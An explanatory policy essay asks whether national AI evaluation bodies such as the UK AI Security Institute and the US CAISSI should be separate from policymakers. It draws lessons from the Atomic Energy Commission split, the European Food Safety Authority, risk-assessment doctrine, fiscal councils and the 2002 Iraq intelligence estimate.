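# Should a national AI evaluation body be separate from policymakers, and would it become a monopoly source of information?

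## What does a national AI evaluation body do, and what would separate it from policy?

A national AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had such a body, or something close to one, by October 2024. The British, American and Japanese institutes were technical government offices with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an office can test a model but relies on other officials to act on the results, and those officials often control its staff, money and publications.

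Both founding bodies have since changed their names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, a change the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), announced at the Munich Security Conference. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that its main role stayed more or less the same.

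In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact day is unclear, but FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described it as "recently renamed" on 28 October. The likely cause is a late-September presidential order for agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

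### From test to decision

An evaluator obtains access to a developer's new model, runs tests, interprets the results and gives advice. Someone in government then decides what to do about the model, and someone enforces the decision. Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic with an unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, went through most of these six steps in the United States in 2026.

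CAISI gets access to models by agreement, because no American law obliges a developer to hand one over. In May 2026 NIST announced voluntary agreements that let CAISI test models before the public could use them, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for such testing in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

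Testing a model before release (pre-deployment testing) gives the developer time to repair a fault before anyone can exploit it, but it requires the developer to share a model that it has a commercial interest in keeping secret. How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access to the model. With the least access, it can only send ordinary queries, as a customer would. Deeper access can include a version without safeguards, permission to retrain the model on new material, or the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that evaluators need at least as much access as misusers will have. If a developer plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to retrain the model, so testing it only with ordinary queries would miss much of the danger. They would apply the same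 rule to some models whose weights the developer plans to keep private, since weights can leak.

The tests range from question sets to long exercises in which a model works by itself with software tools. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US centre, is one of the simpler tests. The harder exercises take a lot of staff time. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to try different set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it failed because of a flawed question.

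Interpreting a test means turning its score into a finding, which states what the test showed and how uncertain that is. FedScoop reported that the best models answered about 67 per cent of DualChem's questions correctly. Whether they would help a novice make something dangerous is a further inference that depends on who wrote the questions and what the novice could have found without the model. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that interpreting a result accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test came about, so designing, running and interpreting tests are hard to divide cleanly between organisations.

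An evaluation body can advise the developer or the government. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI measures what advanced models can do and recommends ways to reduce the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger American centre, reports that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and a related model, Fable, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found. In the US, CAISI appears to have run its own tests days before the model went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities.

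The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The decision was formally the department's, but according to Transformer it came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. Export controls are the department's legal instrument, so CAISI was not responsible for enforcing them either.

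Evaluation in the strict sense ends with findings about a model. Policy authority is the power to set rules, permit or block a release, or direct other agencies in response. Advice falls in between, because recommending a delay means weighing the model's dangers against its benefits.

In practice, policy also enters much earlier. The US centre, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is officially instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Because of that choice of subjects, it will produce few findings on other harms. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is in tension with testing. If the centre found a serious fault in an American model, the finding would be useful evidence for a foreign regulator,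 and the centre is instructed to resist that regulator if the regulation goes too far.

Confusion about where evaluation ends and policy begins also leads people to blame the tester for decisions it cannot make. In a Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time for Britain to review its voluntary approach. She was right to question that approach, since AISI could not have stopped the release whatever its tests had shown.

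### Five questions about separation

An evaluation body is separate from policy to the extent that policymakers do not control it. This separation has at least five parts.

CAISSI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and in July 2026 a minister said it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The organisation chart is only a rough guide to who oversees these bodies. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is still formally part of Commerce, according to an Associated Press report that La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

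Separation also depends on who appoints and removes the body's head. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. A director without a fixed term, or without any rule on the grounds for dismissal, has to consider how the people who can end the appointment will react to each report. It also matters whether individual staff hold policy roles. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

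Control of money can be less visible. Congress votes the US centre's appropriation. In a spending memorandum written before AISI's move, DSIT (2026) noted that ministers could redeploy spare funds during the year. Its breakdown of main spending areas had no separate line for AISI, so Parliament would find it hard to notice a cut to AISI's budget.

Whoever sets the body's agenda decides which models and risks it examines. In May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated earlier agreements with developers to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Even a body that measures carefully can leave the government uninformed if it isn't allowed to measure what matters.

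The last power is the power to stop publication. Transformer reported that the administration halted CAISI's model assessment reports in June 2026. The halt may have been selective or gradual, since NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. A selective halt would arguably do more harm than a complete one, because readers would see only the results that suited the government.

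A body can do well on one of these five questions and badly on another because different people hold the relevant powers. In the American case, Congress controls the appropriation, the commerce secretary issues the directives, and the White House dismissed the director, so a larger appropriation would not have protected Burns. One weakness can also undo the protection that the others give, which is why the five can't simply be added into a score. A minister who can dismiss the director at will, for example, hardly needs a formal veto over reports. For the same reason, readers learn little from the word "independent" alone. The Associated Press applies it to CAISSI in the same sentence that describes the informal reporting line to the White House.

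All five questions concern policymakers, but an evaluator can also depend on the companies it tests. Where access is voluntary, a developer that grants it once may refuse it next time. Araujo and colleagues noted a similar concern among critics of the early institutes, that their close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Independence from ministers would not solve this problem, and might make it worse if the body lost the government's leverage in negotiating access.

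### The main bodies compared

The table uses 2026 figures for the British and American bodies, and 2024 figures from a survey by Araujo and colleagues for those in the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The 2024 figures may be out of date. The survey also listed AISI's funding as £100 million until 2030, whereas the AI Security Institute now gives its budget as £66 million a year.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Power to compel access or block release |
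|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | DSIT; move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet announced July 2026 | No statute of its own | £66m a year | Over 100 technical staff | Neither |
| US centre (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Began under a 2023 executive order, since revoked; duties not in statute | $10m appropriation; about $15m in fiscal 2026 with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's, by Transformer's comparison | Neither |
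| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | €46.5m set-up funding (2024) | No figure in the 2024 survey | Both, through the Commission: it can demand access and can restrict or recall a model on the market |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Government body set up in February 2024 | Unclear (2024) | No figure in the 2024 survey | Neither (2024) |
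| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Existing public body that took on the role in 2024 | No separate statute identified | $37m set-up funding (2022) | No figure in the 2024 survey | No such power reported (2024) |

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the five bodies and the least separation between testing and policy authority, because it both evaluates models and enforces the law on them. AISI has no such powers, but DSIT says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. An evaluator can evidently get access to models without legal compulsion, at least while developers see some benefit in cooperating.

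Press comparisons of British and American funding differ. Transformer put AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, while in November 2026 the Associated Press put it at about eight times. Most of the difference comes from whether a loan to CAISI is counted. According to IFP, CAISI had up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2026, plus a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives up to $15 million for fiscal year 2026.

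Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* equated £120 million with $161 million in October 2026, and at that rate £66 million is about $89 million. This is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's figure, and 8.9 times $10 million. The Associated Press therefore left out the loan, as did Mint's *AI oversight*, which compared the £66 million with $10 million. A ratio of exactly eight would require a British budget of $80 million, so the Associated Press probably rounded or used an older exchange rate.

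Both counts are defensible for their dates. The loan did fund the centre in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, but by November the centre could no longer count on it. Neither ratio seems to include the extra £120 million that the British government promised AISI in October, for an unspecified period, or AISI's priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The practical gap is probably wider than either ratio indicates. IFP estimates that the American centre would need at least $84 million a year to do its existing tasks, which is close to what AISI receives.

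However much money and talent an evaluator has, its government still faces questions of separation, influence and monopoly. The first is how much separation from policymakers the body needs, on which of the five points, and whether separation makes its findings more accurate. The second is whether decision-makers will still listen to a body that stands apart. Members of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee waited almost two months for an answer to their request to meet AISI, so a body near the centre of government can still be distant from other people who need its evidence. The third is whether anyone could tell when an official body is wrong if it alone has deep access to unreleased models.

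## Why keep the people who measure risk apart from the people who decide?

The most familiar of the three main arguments for separation is that it protects analysts from pressure. Officials who have committed themselves to a policy have a motive to influence any analysis that might make it look bad. They can usually do this without falsifying anything, by asking for another round of tests, moving a caveat from the summary to an appendix, or holding a report back, as the American administration reportedly did with CAISI's assessments in June 2026.

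A conflict can also arise inside the evaluator. If a government tells one body both to promote a technology and to police it, the staff have to trade one task against the other even without outside pressure. Money spent on safety tests is not available for development, and a strict finding is a success for the staff who police the technology but a setback for those who promote it. The US centre, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026, has a mild version of this conflict because it both tests American models and defends them against foreign regulation.

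The remaining argument is that outsiders discount findings from an interested party. They are right to do so, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a careful evaluator passes every safe model and mistakenly passes one dangerous model in ten. A reader who learns that a model has passed should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 2 per cent. If the reader suspects that the evaluator waves through half of the dangerous models to please a minister, the same pass leaves a chance of 11 per cent. The evaluator may in fact have done the work perfectly, but the reader can't tell. (The discount runs the other way for bad news. A report of danger is especially convincing when it comes from a body that would have preferred to find safety.)

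### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had all three problems. Congress had told it to develop nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. According to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it as regulator, the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. Another NRC history describes how electricity companies rushed to order reactors in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent.

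The new reactors were also much larger than the old ones. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel in a large reactor might melt its way out of the building meant to contain it. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, but the AEC had little experimental evidence about them. It had planned a reactor to test them but diverted money from that project to the breeder reactor, a new design that its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a national priority.

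In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape and then injected the emergency water, about 90 per cent of which flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The test rig differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the results were far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep them from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor at the time. The AEC then published interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When news of the tests came out, critics demanded a halt to licensing, and the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The hearings led to small but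 important revisions of the criteria, which suggests that the AEC could have dealt with the technical problem openly and with less damage to its reputation.

According to the same history, the AEC's regulators worked conscientiously and imposed requirements that the industry opposed. They got little credit at the time. After a debate between a government radiation expert and a critic of the AEC, one student said, "Dr. Bond sounds good but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

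According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it, though they did not all want the same result. President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo, presumably to get plants approved faster. Congress declared the separation to be in the public interest, and President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. The NRC and an energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. That department is now responsible for nuclear weapons and for promoting nuclear power, and the NRC is responsible for regulation (NRC, *Governing Legislation*).

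The split gave the NRC final authority over safety, so anyone with a reactor programme to protect could not easily overrule it. The law also protected its leaders. *United States Code · Title 42* lists the grounds for which a president may remove a commissioner as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of them, so such a rule protects officials only if the courts enforce it.

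Old habits persisted after the reorganisation. The AEC had commissioned a large study of the chance of a severe reactor accident, and the NRC released the final version in October 1975. The study concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics complained that the data did not support the executive summary's claims about relative risks, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The new agency did correct an overconfident claim that suited the industry, but only after more than three years.

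Two months later, a stuck valve and operator errors melted about half a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A serving NRC commissioner calls the agency "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry" in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry of 1979. The Kemeny Commission's overview, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reports that key officers below the top still held to the AEC's promotional philosophy, even though Congress had changed the agency's duties.

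The inquiry also found faults that had little to do with promotion. The NRC often lacked first-hand information and relied on the industry's own records. It also had too much separation in one respect, because strict rules stopped the commissioners from discussing licensing cases with some of their key staff, which made the agency harder to manage.

The NRC (2014) has since claimed that the split led the way in ensuring credible oversight. That claim deserves some skepticism because the agency is praising its own founding, and its credibility suffered badly at Three Mile Island. It is fairer to say that the split removed one cause of bad regulation and left several others.

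It also left one agency, the NRC, both judging how safe a reactor is and deciding whether to license it. The AEC's history therefore supports separating an evaluator from an organisation that promotes the technology, but it has little bearing on whether the evaluator should also be separate from the regulator.

### The founding of the European Food Safety Authority

The European Union took that further step after the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. The ministry that handled the outbreak was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. The European Commission had a similar problem, because its scientific advisers on animal diseases worked under its agriculture department. In 1997, a European Parliament inquiry accused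 the Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health.

The EU's General Food Law of 2002 created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks and tell the public about them. The Commission and the member states kept the power to manage those risks, including by approving or banning products. They have to take EFSA's opinion into account but may also weigh other legitimate factors. EFSA publishes its opinions, so the public can see when a government departs from one.

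The new arrangement did not end the political disputes. Member states repeatedly failed to agree on genetically modified crops even when EFSA had found no safety problem, and the Commission had to decide without them. In 2015 a change in the law let governments ban the cultivation of such crops for reasons such as farm policy or land use. This was arguably a success for separation, because governments with political objections to the crops could now state them openly instead of disputing EFSA's assessment.

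EFSA's dependence on industry was harder to deal with, and separation from ministers did not remove it. Companies that want a product approved have to supply the safety studies, and many of the scientists who know a subject well have worked with those companies. The European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies in 2012, including EFSA, and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. A further reform in 2019, prompted partly by the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, made many of the industry's studies public.

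### Policy choices inside the measurement

EFSA's design assumes that one organisation can measure a risk and another can use the result to decide what to do. A committee of the US National Research Council had examined that assumption nearly twenty years earlier in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. After a decade of fights over chemicals such as saccharin and asbestos, Congress had asked whether to separate the scientific assessment of such risks from regulation.

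The committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to determine the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management is the choice of what to do, which involves engineering, economic, social and political concerns. An assessment can have four steps. The assessor asks whether a chemical causes a given harm, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is, including the uncertainty. European food law uses almost the same four steps.

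Each step has gaps that data alone can't fill. For example, scientists may know what a chemical does at high doses, but regulators need to know what it does at low ones. The assessor has to choose among several plausible mathematical models to estimate the low-dose effects. An assessor who picks a cautious model because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm has made a policy choice as part of the scientific assessment. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy".

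The committee therefore recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management but advised against separate organisations, mainly because separating the assessors would not give them better data. It considered scarce data the basic problem. Separation would also make assessments less timely and less relevant to the regulator's needs, and a separate body can lose influence that way.

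The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the Red Book chapter on this question, also argues that an agency sending its assessments elsewhere would still need its own scientists to understand them. It adds that the new organisation would have to become politically accountable, because the policy choices involved in assessment would move with the assessors.

This is a serious objection, but the evidence behind it was thin. The committee reviewed the practice of four federal agencies, mostly in the 1970s, and found no clear advantage for any one structure. It admitted that the agencies were hard to compare and that it had relied heavily on its members' experience. It chose not to look at other countries. The Food and Drug Administration, one of the four agencies, paid for the study at the direction of Congress. Finding no clear advantage in such a small and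 mixed sample does little to show that structure makes no difference.

The chapter even contains some evidence for the argument about pressure. In 1980 the workplace safety regulator issued guidelines for deciding which substances cause cancer. The committee noted that the choices in the guidelines reflected the policy views of senior officials at the time, and that their successors were considering changes that reflected their own views. It conceded that organisational separation might help keep such influences out.

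Instead of separation, the committee proposed that agencies write down the basis for each choice, follow guidelines fixed in advance, and have independent scientists review major assessments. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it has built the book's principles into its practice ever since.

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by another National Research Council committee, took the objection further. The committee recommended that scientists, officials and the people affected by a risk discuss what an analysis should cover before it starts, and again as results come in. It thought that the usual model, in which scientists finish an analysis and then summarise it for decision-makers, often left this discussion too late, because an accurate analysis of the wrong question is of little use. On this view, an evaluator that refused all contact with policymakers would do its job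 worse.

### An example with 100 tasks

An invented example shows where measuring risk would end and deciding would begin for an AI model. An evaluator gives a model 100 cyberattack tasks, and it solves 35. The government treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 40 per cent of such tasks. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of the score is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 26 to 44 per cent.

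The danger threshold lies inside that interval. A model with a true success rate of exactly 40 per cent would solve 35 tasks or fewer about 18 per cent of the time, so the test can't rule out that the tested model has reached the threshold. The evaluator can work this out without knowing what the government wants to do.

Whether the model may be released depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous before holding it back, the whole interval has to lie above 40 per cent, which takes a score of at least 50. If the developer must show that the model is safe, the whole interval has to lie below 40 per cent, which takes a score of 30 or less. At any score from 31 to 49, such as 35, the developer may release the model under the first rule but not under the second. Choosing between the rules requires a judgement about whether it is worse to delay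 a safe model or to release a dangerous one, which no statistical method can settle.

| Statement | Finding or decision? |
|---|---|
| The model solved 35 of the 100 tasks. | Finding |
| The 95% interval runs from about 26 to 44%. | Finding, if the tasks are a fair sample |
| The test does not rule out a true success rate of 40%. | Finding, at the usual 95% standard |
| A model that solves 40% of the tasks is too dangerous. | Decision, which should draw on evidence about likely harm |
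| The developer must show that the rate is below 40%. | Decision about the burden of proof |
| An 18% chance of clearing a model at the threshold is acceptable. | Decision about the burden of proof |
| The model is safe to release. | Decision, though it sounds like a finding |

The division is less clean than the table suggests. Suppose the evaluator gave the model one attempt at each task, but with ten attempts it would have solved 46, with an interval from about 36 to 56 per cent. Both scores are correct. Which one matters depends on whether the government is worried about an attacker with time to try again, which is the kind of choice the Red Book describes, so an evaluator that reports only one score has already influenced the decision.

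The 40 per cent threshold is also less reliable than it looks, because a test score does not translate directly into a probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests take place under simplified conditions, whereas real attackers adapt and their attacks have many steps. It adds that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, which in this example would mean using the 44 per cent figure and holding the model back. That may well be good advice, but a government that follows it should say openly that it is putting the burden of proof on the developer.

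More testing would help with part of the problem. If the model solved 140 of 400 tasks, still 35 per cent, the interval would narrow to about 30 to 39.7 per cent, and the model would pass under either rule. The Red Book was right that better data can do more than reorganisation. But four times as many tasks take roughly four times the work, and someone has to decide whether the release can wait.

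### Which parts of the case survive

The objection barely weakens the argument about conflicting duties, which depends on the goals of the evaluator's parent organisation. A parent that wants the industry to grow will still want that however much the measurements involve policy judgments. This is a good reason to keep an evaluator out of a department that mainly promotes technology, but not to separate it from all policymakers. AISI's planned move from the technology department to the Prime Minister's office would probably reduce this conflict, although it would bring the evaluator closer to the political pressure at the centre of government.

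The argument about pressure holds only in part. Ministers are entitled to choose the threshold and the burden of proof, because voters can hold them to account for both. *Understanding Risk* gives them good reason to help choose the questions too. But they have no comparable claim to influence the scoring or hold back an unwelcome result. Even a completely independent evaluator offers little protection if a minister sets the threshold after seeing the score. Officials and evaluators can instead agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the decision rule before the test begins, and the officials can then stay out until the evaluator has reported.

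The objection most weakens the argument about trust. A separate evaluator would still make policy choices, and readers might examine them less closely because they came from an independent body. An evaluator that chose one attempt over ten without saying so would mislead people more if they trusted it. A separate evaluator therefore deserves extra trust only if it publishes its choices along with its scores. Separation might also make the scores more accurate, but that is an empirical question, and the Red Book had too little evidence to answer it.

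## Does independence make official analysis more accurate?

The best data on this question come from budget forecasting, because many governments publish forecasts every year and the outcomes are soon known. Economists judge these forecasts by their bias and accuracy. Bias is the average gap between forecast and outcome, which shows whether forecasters tend to err in one direction. Accuracy depends on the size of the errors in either direction. A finance ministry that is two points too optimistic one year and two points too pessimistic the next has no bias, but its forecasts are too inaccurate to be much use.

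### Official forecasts in 33 countries

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with what happened. On average, governments overestimated the budget balance by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. Errors normally grow with the forecast horizon, but unbiased errors should fall on both sides of the outcome. Here the optimistic bias grew with the horizon, presumably because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking.

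Part of the problem was that growth forecasts were too high, by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points at the same three horizons. When growth was one point lower than forecast, the budget balance was typically about half a point of GDP worse than forecast. By that ratio, optimism about growth would account for roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error in the budget forecast at three years.

Chile was an exception. Since 2000 its government has had to set a target for what the budget balance would be if the economy and the copper price were at their long-run trends. Two panels of outside experts estimate those trends, because a minister who chose them could excuse almost any deficit. Chile's one-year forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4 per cent of GDP for the budget. Frankel credits the panels with preventing over-optimism.

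The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Chile's averages cover 1977 to 2009, but the panels existed for less than a third of that period. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also tended to make pessimistic budget forecasts, without copying Chile's system. A budget forecast that is too low by 1.4 per cent of GDP is still wrong, even if that is a safer error for a finance ministry.

A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Frankel cites a 2000 study by John Frendreis and Raymond Tatalovich, which found that the White House forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) or the Federal Reserve. But politicians can get around an independent forecaster too. Congress has passed tax cuts with expiry dates that their supporters openly intended to extend. This forced the CBO to publish a baseline that showed only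 a limited loss of revenue, which would mislead anyone who read only the headline figure, even if the CBO's arithmetic were perfect.

### Eurozone forecasts and the 3 per cent limit

Eurozone governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, which gives them a reason to forecast that they will. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the financial crisis eurozone governments predicted a breach two years ahead only once, although breaches were fairly common. Governments already over the limit were especially hopeful. Their one-year forecasts were 1.7 per cent of GDP more optimistic than those of European countries outside the euro with similar breaches. A legal threshold for dangerous AI capabilities could similarly tempt whoever tests models against it to find that they fall below it.

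Frankel and Schreger also compared countries with and without an independent body that made its own budget forecasts. They report that such a body reduced the bias in eurozone countries by over 2 per cent of GDP. That figure seems too high because it leaves out another term in the same regression, which shows that governments outside the eurozone with such a body were about 1 per cent of GDP *more* optimistic. With that term included, the difference between eurozone countries with and without an independent forecaster was about 1.3 per cent of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 1.5 per cent for two years ahead, for a country with a balanced budget and output at trend. The difference was larger, at 2.7 to 2.8 per cent, for countries already over the deficit limit.

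According to Frankel and Schreger, no EU country was then legally required to use the independent forecasts. If the bodies did improve the official figures, they probably did so by publishing rival ones.

The authors warn that the comparison may overstate the effect of independence. A country that values honest forecasts is more likely to create an independent forecaster, and might have forecast honestly without one.

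### Newer studies of fiscal councils

Independent bodies of this kind, usually called fiscal councils, check a government's budget plans and often its forecasts. Some also produce their own forecasts. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 in operation at the end of 2024, so economists can compare the same country before and after it created one.

In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues studied how these councils affected forecasts in 27 EU countries. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as a national habit of prudence, and for shocks that hit every country in the same year. They found no clear effect on the bias or accuracy of growth forecasts, and only a weak effect on optimism in budget forecasts. Budget forecast errors shrank by about one per cent of GDP, or two-thirds of the average error, but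 this estimate only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance.

Beetsma and colleagues suggest that competition explains why councils seemed to affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts. Banks and international organisations publish growth forecasts, so a government that strays too far from them stands out. Far fewer outsiders have the information to forecast a country's budget, and a council can break the government's near-monopoly on these forecasts. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly.

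The method can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. A new finance minister who takes budgeting seriously might create a council and also tell the ministry's own forecasters to be realistic, and the council would get credit for the effects of both. Researchers sometimes solve this by finding an outside event that affects whether a country creates a council but has no other effect on its forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues looked for such an event and found none suitable. They also tried to learn whether councils with legal independence or protected budgets did better than others, but they could not separate the effects of these features with their data. The study is therefore evidence about having a council, and only indirectly about how independent it should be.

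*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) makes a stronger causal claim. It studies 55 European and Latin American countries that introduced councils at different times, or not at all, between 1998 and 2019, and uses those without a council to estimate how forecasts might have changed anyway. Councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. The delay fits the paper's explanation that governments become more careful as repeated scrutiny puts their reputation at risk. This is the best evidence so far that councils cause better forecasts, though it assumes that forecasts in countries with and without councils would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

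Less optimism does not always mean more accuracy. In *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, Cronin and McQuinn (2020) found that official growth forecasts had become too pessimistic in 2013 to 2018, after EU reforms had given independent bodies a role in most member states. The paper also reports an earlier study by two European Commission staff members, Jankovics and Sherwood, who found that councils had reduced optimism but not improved accuracy. They thought the recovery from the financial crisis might explain the change, since any forecaster looks cautious when the economy is growing.

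Independent forecasters can also repeat the errors of the people they are meant to check. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, studied deficit forecasts for 15 European countries by governments, the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The international forecasts had some of the same problems as the governments' forecasts. Merola and Pérez explain that staff at the international bodies lacked inside information and tried to infer it from the government's figures, which also contained the government's political bias. An AI evaluator that learns about a model mainly from its developer could pick up the developer's bias in the same way.

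These studies suggest that an independent body probably reduces optimism in official forecasts, at least where the government would otherwise be almost the only forecaster. It may also make forecasts more accurate, but that gain is smaller and less certain.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Intelligence analysis resembles AI evaluation more than budgeting does, because the evidence is often secret and the subject may be hiding something. American intelligence analysts are also formally separate from policymakers.

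In September 2002, before voting on a war with Iraq, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. An estimate normally takes months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks, on 1 October. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

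The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Their department still agreed, on other grounds, that the nuclear programme had restarted.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented from the nuclear judgement as a whole. It did not see a compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and refused to predict when Iraq might have them. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical weapons. INR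 had been right about the nuclear programme, but had joined the other agencies in believing that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

INR's dissent is evidence against the simple theory that separation from policymakers makes analysis more accurate. The bureau belongs to a policy department and reports to the secretary of state, whereas the CIA, which got the tubes wrong, belongs to no department. A small group of experienced analysts who were allowed to disagree did better than a larger agency that was formally more separate from policymakers. Their dissent had little influence, however. The public version of the estimate, released on 4 October, left out INR's alternative view of the nuclear programme and many of the original's qualifications. Congress authorised the war a week later, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the tubes to the United Nations as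 evidence, while acknowledging that experts disagreed about them.

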